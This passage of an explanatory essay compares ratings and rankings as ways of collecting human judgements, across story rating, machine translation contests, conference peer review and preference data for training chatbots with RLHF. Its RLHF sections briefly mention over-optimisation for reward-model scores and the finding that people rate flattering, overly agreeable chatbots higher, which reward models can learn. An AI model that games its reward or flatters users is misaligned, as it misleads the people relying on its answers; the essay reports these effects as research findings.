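They tested the idea with 90 crowd workers, who read five stories from each of five sources: human writers and four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The workers rated every story from 1 to 5 and also gave probabilities. The researchers expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, humans to beat the smallest model, and humans to tie with the largest. The probabilities matched all five expectations, while the ratings matched only two.

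The ratings matched expectations better than this count suggests. They put all four models in the expected order, though two of the differences were not statistically significant. In the remaining mismatch, workers rated the largest model's stories 0.39 points higher than the human ones, where a tie was expected. That expectation came from an earlier study in which people couldn't tell the two apart, but people who can't tell which story a human wrote may still prefer one of them.

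Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a shortage of data can't explain the missing differences, because their tests had almost a 100% chance of detecting effects of the size they observed. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since such tests should have found those effects significant. The experiment is a good reason to try the probability question, but weaker evidence that ratings misrepresented what workers thought.

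### The translation contest that changed its mind

The organisers of WMT, a yearly contest between machine translation systems, have used both scores and rankings on a large scale. In 2006, contestants and other volunteers gave translations two scores from 1 to 5, one for fluency, where 5 meant "flawless English", and one for adequacy, meaning how much of the original meaning survived.

Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, report that the judges used these scales differently. One judge's average fluency score was 2.33 and another's was 3.67, while average adequacy scores ranged from 2.56 to 4.13. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since the judges had seen different systems. But translations into German, which did worst on an automatic measure, got higher average scores from the judges than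 translations into French, which did best. Koehn and Monz attribute this to the different judges for each language.

Koehn and Monz noticed that judges, who saw five translations of a sentence at once, tended to use the scores to rank them. If one translation was perfect and two had flaws, a judge might give 5, 4 and 3. If all three were muddled, the same judge might give 4, 3 and 2. The 4 in the first group would go to a much better translation than the 4 in the second. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each judge's average score for a sentence from that judge's scores for it, which kept the differences between translations of the same sentence but discarded the overall level.

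The organisers therefore tried asking for rankings directly. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes a contest in which more than 100 people gave over 81,000 judgements, made up of five-point scores, rankings of whole sentences and rankings of highlighted phrases. The researchers gave two reasons for the change besides the habit of ranking. Judges had no guidance on how many errors separated one score from the next, so they invented their own rules. They also seemed unable to separate fluency from adequacy, since their scores for the two were highly correlated.

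Ethayarajh and Jurafsky summarise the result by saying that people took longer and agreed less when they gave scores than when they ranked. WMT's organisers dropped the five-point scales after 2007, and slides from WMT (2016) list sentence ranking as a method in every contest from 2007 to 2016. In the later years, judges ranked five translations at a time. The organisers treated each ranking as ten pairwise comparisons and used TrueSkill, a method for estimating video-game players' skill from their match results, to turn the comparisons into a score for each system.

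In 2016, the organisers tried scores again alongside rankings, this time from 0 to 100, and called the method "direct assessment". Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, argued for using scores alone in 2017. The scores put systems in nearly the same order as the rankings and took less time. Graham estimated that ranking took about eight hours of judging per system, while scoring 500 translations, which might be enough, would take about two and a half. Her conservative estimate was that scoring would halve the time. Scores also gave an absolute measure of quality, which rankings don't. The organisers made direct assessment the standard method in 2017.

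| Years | Main ways of judging |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| 2007 | Scores from 1 to 5, and rankings |
| 2008 to 2015 | Rankings |
| 2016 | Rankings, with a trial of scores from 0 to 100 |
| From 2017 | Scores from 0 to 100 |
| From 2021 | Marking of errors by experts introduced |

The return to scores was consistent with the reasons for leaving them, because the organisers were ranking whole systems, and averaging hundreds of scores removes much of the noise in individual ones. Scoring was less suited to judging a single translation, which needed 15 or more scores for a reliable result, according to Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*.

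### Crowd scores and professional translators

As machine translation improved, direct assessment started ranking good human translations below machine output, according to 2021 work cited by Song and colleagues. Collecting more scores could not fix this. The organisers then introduced a method in which experts mark each error and label its type and severity (major or minor). A formula turns the errors into a score. The experts also see the surrounding text, because a sentence can look fine by itself but be wrong in context.

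This is evidence that crowd workers' scores and professional translators' judgements can rank systems differently, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the new method also changed the question and the amount of context. The earlier judges weren't all crowd workers either, since Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say the contest hired translators. A professional who gave a quick score out of 100 might also have missed the errors.

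Non-experts and experts agreed fairly well in an easier field. Belz and Kow mention an earlier experiment in which ship's captains and lay people rated weather forecasts, and the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.85. But if most systems are clearly good or clearly bad, two groups' ratings can be highly correlated even when the groups disagree about which system is best.

Non-experts may be at a particular disadvantage when rating good translations. An awkward sentence is easy to notice, but finding a fluent sentence with a subtly wrong meaning requires carefully comparing it with the original. Comparing two translations wouldn't necessarily help, because non-experts might all prefer the more fluent one.

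### Two translations side by side

Song and colleagues tested whether comparison helps professionals. Eighteen professional translators judged news translations from the 2023 contest, eight of them working from Chinese to English and ten from English to German. They used three methods: marking the errors in a single translation, marking the errors in two translations of the same text side by side, and only saying whether one of two translations was better, much better, or about the same as the other. The same three people judged each translation under all three methods.

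| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, but can handle more than two judges. Agreement was low under all three methods, partly because the researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Choosing the better translation without marking errors raised agreement by at most 0.02. Song and colleagues suggest that people who give only a preference have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and may each do so differently.

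Seeing two translations together helped much more with consistency. When both contained the same error, translators who worked on one at a time marked it the same way in both 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German. With the translations side by side, this rose to 68% and 79%. It also rose to 47% and 64% for translations that the translators hadn't seen together. Marking an error in one translation but missing it in the other makes equally good translations look different, which probably explains why there were fewer ties when people judged one at a time.

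All three methods gave the same result for which system was better in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, translators who gave only a preference chose a different system from those who marked errors, but by a margin small enough to be chance. One pair compared a human translation with one by OpenAI's GPT-4. The human translation came out ahead under all three methods, although the difference was far from significant when translators marked errors side by side.

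Choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors one at a time, so it was the cheapest way to rank two systems. But it didn't show what was wrong with a translation, and frequent ties made small differences harder to detect.

The timing of the experiment may have exaggerated the advantage of seeing translations side by side. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024, when they had more experience. The researchers also excluded one unusual translator from the main Chinese results, which removed 157 of the 377 passages. Since none of the methods used a score out of 100, the study doesn't show whether comparisons are better than direct assessment. Song and colleagues suggest that seeing translations side by side might raise agreement more among crowd workers than among professionals, but they didn't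 test this.

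## Conference reviewers who use the same scale differently

Most reviewers for a scientific conference are experts, as the professional translators were, but each sees only a tiny part of the submissions. In *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) studied a large machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. It received 2,425 papers, and 3,242 reviewers wrote 13,674 reviews, about four each.

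Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 for technical quality, originality, potential impact and clarity. The organisers tried to give the numbers a fixed meaning by defining a 3 as the top 30% of submissions, a 4 as the top 3%, and a 5 as one paper in a thousand. The analysis still found "significant miscalibration". A reviewer who has read four papers can't tell which of them belong in the top 3% of 2,425 submissions, and has to guess from memories of other papers. Seniority didn't obviously help, since the volunteer reviewers, most of them PhD students, gave scores with about the same bias and variance as the reviewers the organisers had invited.

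Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, found a similar amount of miscalibration when people scored the reviews themselves.

A common response is to keep only each reviewer's ranking of the papers. For example, the method in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the judges' comparisons into one ranking, with more weight for consistent judges, and takes the scale from a computer model's scores. It then averages any model scores that are out of order with the ranking. If the judges rank three papers from worst to best and the model gives them 6, 8 and 7, the final scores are 6, 7.5 and 7.5.

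Discarding the scores and using only each reviewer's ranking requires reviewers who have each read at least two papers. If each has read only one, there are no rankings, and the organiser can only choose between papers at random. Companies face the same problem when they test two versions of a website and show each visitor only one.

### Beating a coin toss with two scores

Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that the organiser can do better than a coin toss without knowing anything about how either reviewer uses the scale. Suppose paper X is better than paper Y. A strict reviewer would give X a 5 and Y a 4, and a generous one would give them 9 and 8, as Ann and Ben did. The organiser randomly assigns one paper to each reviewer, so the two possible assignments are equally likely.

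| Who reviews X | Score of X | Score of Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Generous reviewer | 9 | 4 | +5 |

Choosing the paper with the higher score is right in one case and wrong in the other, so it is no better than a coin toss. But the gap is larger when it favours the better paper. To see why, write a(X) for the strict reviewer's score of X, b(X) for the generous reviewer's, and so on. The two differences add up to

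[a(X) − b(Y)] + [b(X) − a(Y)] = [a(X) − a(Y)] + [b(X) − b(Y)]

The right-hand side is the gap the strict reviewer sees between the papers plus the gap the generous reviewer sees. Both gaps are positive because each reviewer would give the better paper a higher score. Here each gap is 1, so their sum is 2, the same as −3 + 5.

The organiser can use this by trusting large gaps more than small ones. Suppose the organiser picks the higher-scoring paper with probability 0.5 + 0.05 × the gap. If the strict reviewer has X, Y scores 3 points higher, so the organiser correctly picks X only 35% of the time. If the generous reviewer has X, X scores 5 points higher and the organiser picks it 75% of the time. The average is 55%. If the generous reviewer scored even higher, giving 10 and 9, the two figures would be 30% and 80%, and the average would still be 55%.

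Wang and Shah use a more general rule that also works on a scale with no upper limit. One version picks the higher score with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × gap / (1 + gap). In this example, this version would be right 52% of the time.

Wang and Shah also prove that a rule must include an element of chance to beat a coin toss for every possible pair of reviewers. Always picking the paper with the higher score fails when one reviewer's lowest score is above the other's highest. A fixed rule that sometimes picks the paper with the lower score fails for some pairs of papers when both reviewers use the scale in the same way. A conference would therefore have to let chance affect its decisions. Authors might object, although *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) cites a survey in which researchers supported randomised decisions.

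### A small gain under strict conditions

The argument assumes that both reviewers would agree on which paper is better. If the generous reviewer would give Y a 9 and X an 8, the two gaps would cancel out and the organiser would be right half the time. The gain also disappears if each reviewer would give both papers the same score, and many scores at NIPS were tied. Wang and Shah extend the result to noisy scores. They limit it to careful judgements, such as peer review, in which people's scores match how they would rank the items, which was often not true of the crowd workers' scores.

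Random assignment matters just as much. NIPS matched reviewers to papers by subject and reviewers' requests, and partly by hand. If such a system always sent X to the strict reviewer, the organiser's rule would be right only 35% of the time.

Even when the conditions hold, the gain is small. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the papers' true values lay between 0 and 1, and one of the two reviewers added a full point to every score. Their rule reduced the share of wrong decisions from 50% to about 45%. When both reviewers reported the true values, the same rule was wrong about 38% of the time, whereas picking the paper with the higher score would never have been wrong.

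When each paper has several reviewers, Wang and Shah pair each reviewer of X with a reviewer of Y, apply the rule to every pair, and take a majority vote. The table compares this method, with the 0.05 rule, to averaging the scores when half the reviewers are strict and half are generous, as in the example.

| Reviewers per paper | Majority vote is right | Averaging is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
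| 3 | 57% | 50% |
| 101 | about 84% | over 99.9% |

Averaging catches up as reviewers are added because random assignment then gives each paper a similar mix of strict and generous reviewers. Wang and Shah prove that averaging can still fail with any number of reviewers, for example if one reviewer's scores are so high that whichever paper gets them wins. Their method guards against these extreme cases but wastes information in milder ones.

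The idea also extends to longer rankings, in which each reviewer scores two papers. The method starts with a ranking that agrees with every reviewer's order. It then uses the scores only to decide whether to swap neighbouring papers whose order the reviewers' rankings don't determine. If all rankings are equally likely at the start, this method has a better chance of finding the whole correct ranking than any method that uses only the orders. In simulations, the advantage shrank as the number of papers grew, because the method only swaps neighbours.

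### Correcting for a reviewer's style

Organisers more often try to remove the miscalibration. The usual model is

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's offset + noise

The offset is positive for a generous reviewer and negative for a strict one. The simplest correction is to subtract each reviewer's average score from their scores, which works if all reviewers receive papers of similar average quality. If two reviewers use the scale identically but one gets better papers, this correction removes a real difference in quality.

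| | Original scores | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with strong papers | 7, 8, 9 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Reviewer with weak papers | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, +1 |

The original scores were right. After the correction, the best weak paper ties with the best strong one and beats the other two.

This kind of luck matters less when reviewers read more. If the quality of papers has a standard deviation of one point, the average quality of five random papers has a standard deviation of 0.45, and that of 80 papers only 0.11. Subtracting each reviewer's average is worthwhile only if reviewers' offsets vary by more than roughly that amount, and noise in the scores raises that threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses two realistic cases. Each reviewer scores 80 proposals in the case based on the Swiss National Science Foundation, which applies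 this model to grant proposals, and five papers in the case based on computer science conferences.

John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah, who quote him, attribute such problems to small samples.

Papers that two reviewers share provide better evidence. If one reviewer gives a paper 5 and another gives it 9, the difference can't be due to the paper, though it includes the noise in both reviews. Reviewers from different fields also rarely share papers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 papers submitted to another machine learning conference, ICLR, between 2021 and 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5 out of 10, the conference accepted 52.6% in the five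 most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful.

Those figures exaggerate the usual difference. They come from the highest and lowest of 55 topics, with about 80 papers each. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points between those extremes. In 2026, the median gap between two topics at that score was 6 points. Topic still helped predict acceptance after the researchers accounted for score and year (p = 0.018), so the effect is probably real.

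However, acceptance rates don't show which fields have strict reviewers. The chairs who make final decisions might be correcting for strict reviewers, or they might know something about the papers that the scores don't reflect. Xu and colleagues stress that papers with equal scores may not be equally good. Subtracting each topic's average score could therefore repeat the table's mistake across a whole field.

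A second correction subtracts a reviewer's average score and then divides by the spread of their scores, to allow for people who use only a narrow part of the scale. Suppose one reviewer gives 5, 5 and 6 and another gives 2, 5 and 9. Both average 5.3. After dividing by the standard deviation, the 6 becomes +1.4 and the 9 becomes +1.3, so the 6 ranks higher. This makes sense if the first reviewer avoids extreme scores, but not if that reviewer happened to get three mediocre papers. With only two papers per reviewer, any two different scores become +1 and −1, so the correction keeps only their order.

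Both corrections also assume that one reviewer's scale is a shifted or stretched version of another's. Wang and Shah imagine two reviewers scoring from 0 to 1, where the first reviewer's 0.2 means the same as the second's 0.1, but the first's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. A straight-line conversion that fits both points would turn the first reviewer's 0.4 into 1.7, which is off the scale.

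Asking every reviewer to score the same reference paper avoids the problem of unequal piles. If the strict reviewer gives it a 4 and the generous one gives it an 8, X's score of 5 is one point above the reference and Y's score of 8 is level with it, so X ranks higher. But any error a reviewer makes in scoring the reference affects all of their adjusted scores. With one reference paper, the correction reduces the overall error only if reviewers' offsets vary by more than the noise in a single score. Scoring the reference also adds a quarter to the work of someone who reviews four papers, and a single reference can't reveal whether two reviewers' scales differ in shape.

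### Rating first and comparing later

An organiser who needs only a few winners doesn't have to place every item accurately. Judges can use quick ratings to eliminate the weak items, then compare the rest. The quickest rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shows only whether an item passed the judge's own threshold.

Differences between judges' thresholds can be useful, because a strict judge's votes pick out the best items and a generous judge's votes pick out the worst. If everyone had the same threshold and made no errors, their votes could only sort the items into two groups. But producing a full ranking from such votes takes many people. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) proves lower limits on how many are needed when their thresholds are unknown. On a scale with k points, the limit falls by a factor of k − 1, so the limit for a five-point scale is a quarter of the limit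 for thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine ratings and comparisons in one model. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at the threshold. For thumbs-up votes, this is again the Bradley-Terry model with the threshold in place of the second item's quality, apart from the choice of unit. The model estimates the threshold and the items' qualities together from the answers.

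They tested the model on simulated answers about 100 items. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the computer chose items at random, comparisons alone did slightly better than ratings alone or an even mix. In a second set of simulations, accuracy mattered most for the best items, comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings, and early ratings determined which pairs to compare. Under those conditions, the mix did better than either format alone. In the most favourable case, the estimates' correlation with the true values, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with both.

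That case used the equivalent of 1,000 ratings per item, which few organisers could collect. It also let the same person rate an item many times with independent errors, which Fageot and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Part of the improvement came from choosing pairs well, because the comparisons-only version chose them at random, but an organiser could also use earlier comparisons to choose pairs. The model has a single threshold for everyone, so the simulations don't test whether it can handle strict and generous reviewers.

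Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, used much smaller budgets and chose the pairs carefully in the comparisons-only version. Their method keeps a running estimate of each item's quality and of that estimate's uncertainty. At each step, it picks the rating or comparison that should most reduce, per unit of budget, the expected loss from putting items on the wrong side of the cut-off. Near the end, it switches to evaluations that could immediately change the selection.

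In their simulations, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was correct 75% of the time and a comparison 85% of the time. A rating used one unit of the budget, a comparison used two or three, and the budget was four units per item. With 40 items, that was enough for 160 ratings, or 53 comparisons at three units each. When the goal was to choose the best two of 40, the method used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings. It spread these almost evenly at first and then concentrated on the stronger items. In the second half, it gradually moved to comparisons between items near the cut-off.

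Goldberger and Rudi measured how far the total quality of the chosen items fell short of the best possible choice. Using only ratings made this shortfall 1.34 to 15.9 times as large, because ratings don't separate items of similar quality well. When a comparison cost two units, using only comparisons worked about as well as mixing them with ratings. When the cost rose to three, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture. Adding ratings is therefore worthwhile mainly when they cost much less than comparisons.

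A simpler schedule that used the first half of the budget for ratings and the second half for comparisons did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. It still relied on the computer to choose which items to rate or compare.

All of these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the accuracies and costs. Goldberger and Rudi did test judges with different thresholds that the method didn't account for. This kind of miscalibration had little effect, changing the loss by between −7% and +3%. When judges were much more accurate than the method assumed, the loss was 41% higher with 80 items and 74% higher with 160. The method became overconfident about items with several early thumbs-ups and started comparing them before it had rated enough of the others.

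Conferences would find it hard to choose evaluations one at a time, because reviewers need weeks to read their papers. When Goldberger and Rudi divided the work into four rounds, the loss was 31% to 145% higher than with one at a time.

The effort involved would also be different, because reading the paper takes most of a reviewer's time. Fageot and colleagues point out that somebody who has already analysed several long items can compare them with little extra effort. A conference could therefore collect both scores and rankings from the same reading. The organisers of NIPS 2016 tried this after the reviews were in, and 2,189 reviewers ranked the papers they had scored. The organisers didn't use the rankings to choose papers, but Shah, Tabibian and colleagues found that the rankings could help separate papers with tied scores and identify inconsistent reviews automatically.

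## Human judgements used to train AI systems

Developers of chatbots train them on people's judgements, so one person's opinion of two answers can affect how a system later responds to everyone else. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of the model's outputs, called preference data, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

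The second step turns comparisons into numbers. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference into a predicted chance that the person would make that choice. Training then adjusts the reward model to make this penalty as small as possible over all the choices people made:

penalty = −ln(predicted chance of the person's actual choice)

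Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 to the answer the person chose and 2 to the other one. These scores imply only a 27% chance of the actual choice, so the penalty is 1.31. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 73% and the penalty 0.31. After enough adjustments to reduce the penalty, the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged. The language model therefore trains on numeric scores without any person having to give one.

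These scores only approximate what people want. Lambert warns that training can over-optimise a system for the reward model's scores, so developers limit how far training can move the system from its starting point. He adds that RLHF is now one of several training methods. Where a computer can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. They use human preferences mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, where judges have no right answer to check against.

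### Asking non-experts to compare video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. They wanted it to work for goals that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate. It is hard to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, and a rough formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. A person can't easily demonstrate a movement for a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. But someone with no technical knowledge can watch the robot and say whether it is getting closer to the goal.

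Another reason for using a reward model was to save human time. These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could score. With the reward model providing most of the scores, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

The judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about each task. They compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, taking three to five seconds over each pair, and could also call two clips equal or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers assumed a judge would answer at random 10% of the time, since people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, although the researchers were the judges for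 that task.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they had found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. Their test of the two formats didn't check this, because a computer supplied both kinds of answer. It used the true rewards to report either a clip's total or which of two clips had the higher total.

For the robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, even though the scores were exactly right and contained more information. The researchers attribute this to the size of the rewards, which varied so much that the reward model had difficulty predicting the scores. In the Atari games, they had avoided this difficulty by reducing the rewards to little more than plus or minus, and neither format was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore help with training even when scores contain no human error, but the test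 did not measure how much human error they remove.

### Students judging chatbot answers both ways

For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 graduate students in computer science to judge 720 conversations from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Each conversation had two possible chatbot answers. Half of the conversations came from the part of the dataset about being helpful and half from the part about avoiding harm. Each student received about 40 conversations.

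In one format, the students saw each answer separately and rated its quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose the better one or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. Each student judged the same material in both formats, at different times and in a different order. Two students judged each item.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With their weights, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. They also took the difference between each student's two ratings to see which answer the student had implicitly preferred.

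| Agreement between two students | Separate ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, ratings or graded preferences | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted kappa, which answer was better | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same verdict on which was better | 54% | 59% |
| Only one student saw a difference | 32% | 22% |
| Opposite verdicts | 14% | 19% |

Ratings do slightly better in the first row, but that row compares different things. Two students can agree on ratings because both answers are good in some conversations and bad in others, and that agreement doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. The second row is the fairer comparison, and its difference of 0.02 is smaller than the expected margin of error for 720 pairs.

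The other rows show how the formats can look different and still have almost the same kappa. When students compared the answers directly, they gave the same verdict more often but also contradicted each other more often, apparently because they were forced to look for a difference. When they rated the answers separately, it was more common for one student to see a difference and the other not to.

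Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preferences are easier to give or less ambiguous than ratings. That conclusion is reasonable for these students and this material. It also fits the results for taglines, where crowd workers who compared two items agreed with each other about as little as those who scored them.

### When one person's two verdicts differ

The researchers also compared each student's ratings with the same student's preferences. The two matched strictly in 60% of cases. In another 28%, the student saw a difference between the answers in one format but not the other, and in the remaining 12% the student favoured opposite answers. A student's ratings and preferences matched only slightly more often than two different students' preferences did (59%), though outright reversals were rarer than between two students.

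Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. The students might, for example, notice a factual error when reading an answer alone but pay more attention to tone when they see two answers together. However, the students never repeated either format, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked workers to rate the same words again, 37% of the ratings changed, so ordinary inconsistency over time could explain much of the mismatch between the students' two formats.

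In a larger study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four chatbots side by side, then rank them and rate each conversation from 0 to 100 in the same sitting. Participants repeated this for four kinds of conversation, such as one about a controversial subject. In 68.8% of trials, they ranked first the chatbot they had rated highest. Over the full order of four, the average Kendall's tau was 0.57, which, ignoring ties, means that the ratings and rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The passage of time can't easily explain the disagreements, so either the format changes some judgements or people are inconsistent within minutes.

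Equal ratings explain part of the difference between ratings and rankings in some studies. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people rated two answers equally in 40.8% of cases, but called them equal in only 30.9% when ranking them. Ratings and rankings were more often consistent when the two ratings differed. Equal scores had a similar effect when crowd workers judged circles.

### "Quality" without a definition

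Dsouza and Kovatchev told the students to rate quality but deliberately didn't define it, to allow for personal interpretations. In one conversation in the data, a person insists on stealing a car, and both answers discourage it. One suggests using Uber or Lyft instead, while the other explains that the law exists for a reason. A student who thinks quality means usefulness may prefer the first, and one who thinks it means taking a clear moral position may prefer the second. They could disagree about these answers whatever rating format they used.

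This limits what the test can show about the formats. A more specific question might have shown a larger advantage for comparisons, or for ratings.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which comparisons gave more robust results than ratings. In one, by Carlson and Montgomery, online workers compared political texts on a stated quality, such as which of two campaign advertisements was more negative towards the candidates it mentioned. Their comparisons measured these qualities more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. However, the workers were answering a much narrower question than "which answer is better?"

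A narrower question can also improve ratings. In *TN-Eval* (2025), two judges rated notes from behavioural therapy sessions using either a general rating scale or a list of smaller, more objective points to check. The list raised agreement on completeness, conciseness and faithfulness to the session. On the general scale, machine-written notes scored higher than human ones for all three qualities, but with the list, the human notes scored higher for faithfulness. The judges were experts, so the benefit may not be the same size for non-experts, though people who don't know what to look for could plausibly need the list even more.

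The students had also attended a one-hour interactive training session, with examples of helpful answers, harmful answers and false claims. These examples could have given them shared reference points, so that they used the rating scale more consistently with one another than untrained crowd workers would. Because all the students had the same training, the experiment can't show which format benefited more from it. The students were also computer scientists, so they had expertise in the technology behind the chatbots they judged, but not in many of the topics they read about.

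### Two judges for each item

Dsouza and Kovatchev also conclude that the difficulty of judging an item depends more on the format than on the item itself. They called an item ambiguous if the two students judging it were at least three points apart. Few items were ambiguous in both formats (an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means the same items), and the size of the disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. But with only two judges, a disagreement doesn't show whether an item is hard or whether one student misread it.

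Some of that low overlap would appear even if each item's difficulty were fixed. If an item divides people evenly, two randomly chosen judges will still agree about it half the time, so it might look ambiguous on one occasion and clear on the next. Five or ten judges per item would measure difficulty much better.

Removing the ambiguous items raised the weighted kappas to about 0.7, and Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest doing this before training on the data. But removing the largest disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so the higher figure doesn't show that the remaining judgements are more accurate. Combining the ratings and preferences for each item left agreement over the whole dataset about the same.

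### Small differences and shared tastes

In the study by Kirk and colleagues, scores distinguished two chatbots that rankings did not. The researchers had trained one chatbot on preferences pooled from many people and adapted the other to each participant's own earlier judgements. The personalised chatbot scored 1.46 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, which was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the difference was not significant in the analysis of which chatbot ranked first (p = 0.31).

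This fits the idea that rankings discard the size of a difference, but the evidence is modest because the average difference was tiny and the p-value was not far below the usual limit of 0.05. The participants could also see all four conversations while scoring them, so the result supports scoring items side by side more than scoring them alone.

People favoured longer answers whether they were ranking chatbots or rating them. For every extra 100 characters a chatbot wrote, its odds of coming first rose by 15% and its rating rose by 0.64 points. People also gave higher ratings to chatbots that flattered them or agreed with them too readily, even after the researchers accounted for length, and the rankings leaned the same way. A reward model trained on either kind of judgement could learn these preferences.

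### A medical error and a spelling slip

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons leave out how much each difference matters, which can lead developers to choose the wrong model. In their example, two models answer three questions. Model A wins the first comparison by avoiding a dangerous medical error, and Model B wins the other two with slightly better spelling and style.

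| Question | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | 100 |
| Second question | B | 0.2 |
| Third question | B | 0.2 |

Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But its improvements are worth 0.4 in total, and Model A's single improvement is worth 100, so almost anyone would choose A.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that learns only which of two answers to the same question is better can guarantee choosing the best available model. For example, two developers might agree that Model A gives the better answer to a medical question and Model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem. If one developer cares more about medicine and the other cares more about poetry, A is the best model for the first and B is the best for the second. But their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only those comparisons must recommend the same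 model to both, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the two developers would answer every one identically. The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of comparison, though. For example, the two developers would answer differently if asked whether the medical or the poetic improvement matters more. People could also compare whole models, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky did with writers of stories. Whitfill and Slocum point out that this can be very slow, since someone might need weeks to decide between two large models.

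The theorem matters because training can improve some answers while making others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test questions while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. Overall performance improved, but the measure of error was worse than at the start for 27% of the questions. Comparisons alone don't show which of these trade-offs people would accept.

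### Why disagreement doesn't measure importance

The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the distance between two answers from how often people choose each one, so it measures how reliably people prefer one answer rather than how much the difference matters to them. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. If both choices are close to unanimous, the formula estimates about the same distance between the answers in each pair.

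Whitfill and Slocum write that most training datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody can observe how often people would choose each answer. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but it still learns only how often people would choose each answer.

The problem may be worse with non-experts. A lay judge can see a spelling mistake immediately but may not recognise a wrong dose of medicine. Judges might choose the correctly spelled answer 95% of the time and the medically correct one only 60% of the time, so the formula would treat the spelling mistake as the more serious fault. Asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer wouldn't solve this, because they can't judge the importance of an error they don't notice.

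Whitfill and Slocum also make a weaker argument against the formula, based on the spread of the strengths people reported. They expected a bell-shaped curve called the logistic, and found one with a sharper peak. But the formula describes how verdicts on one pair vary, and doesn't require the gaps between different pairs to follow any particular curve.

### What people would pay for a better answer

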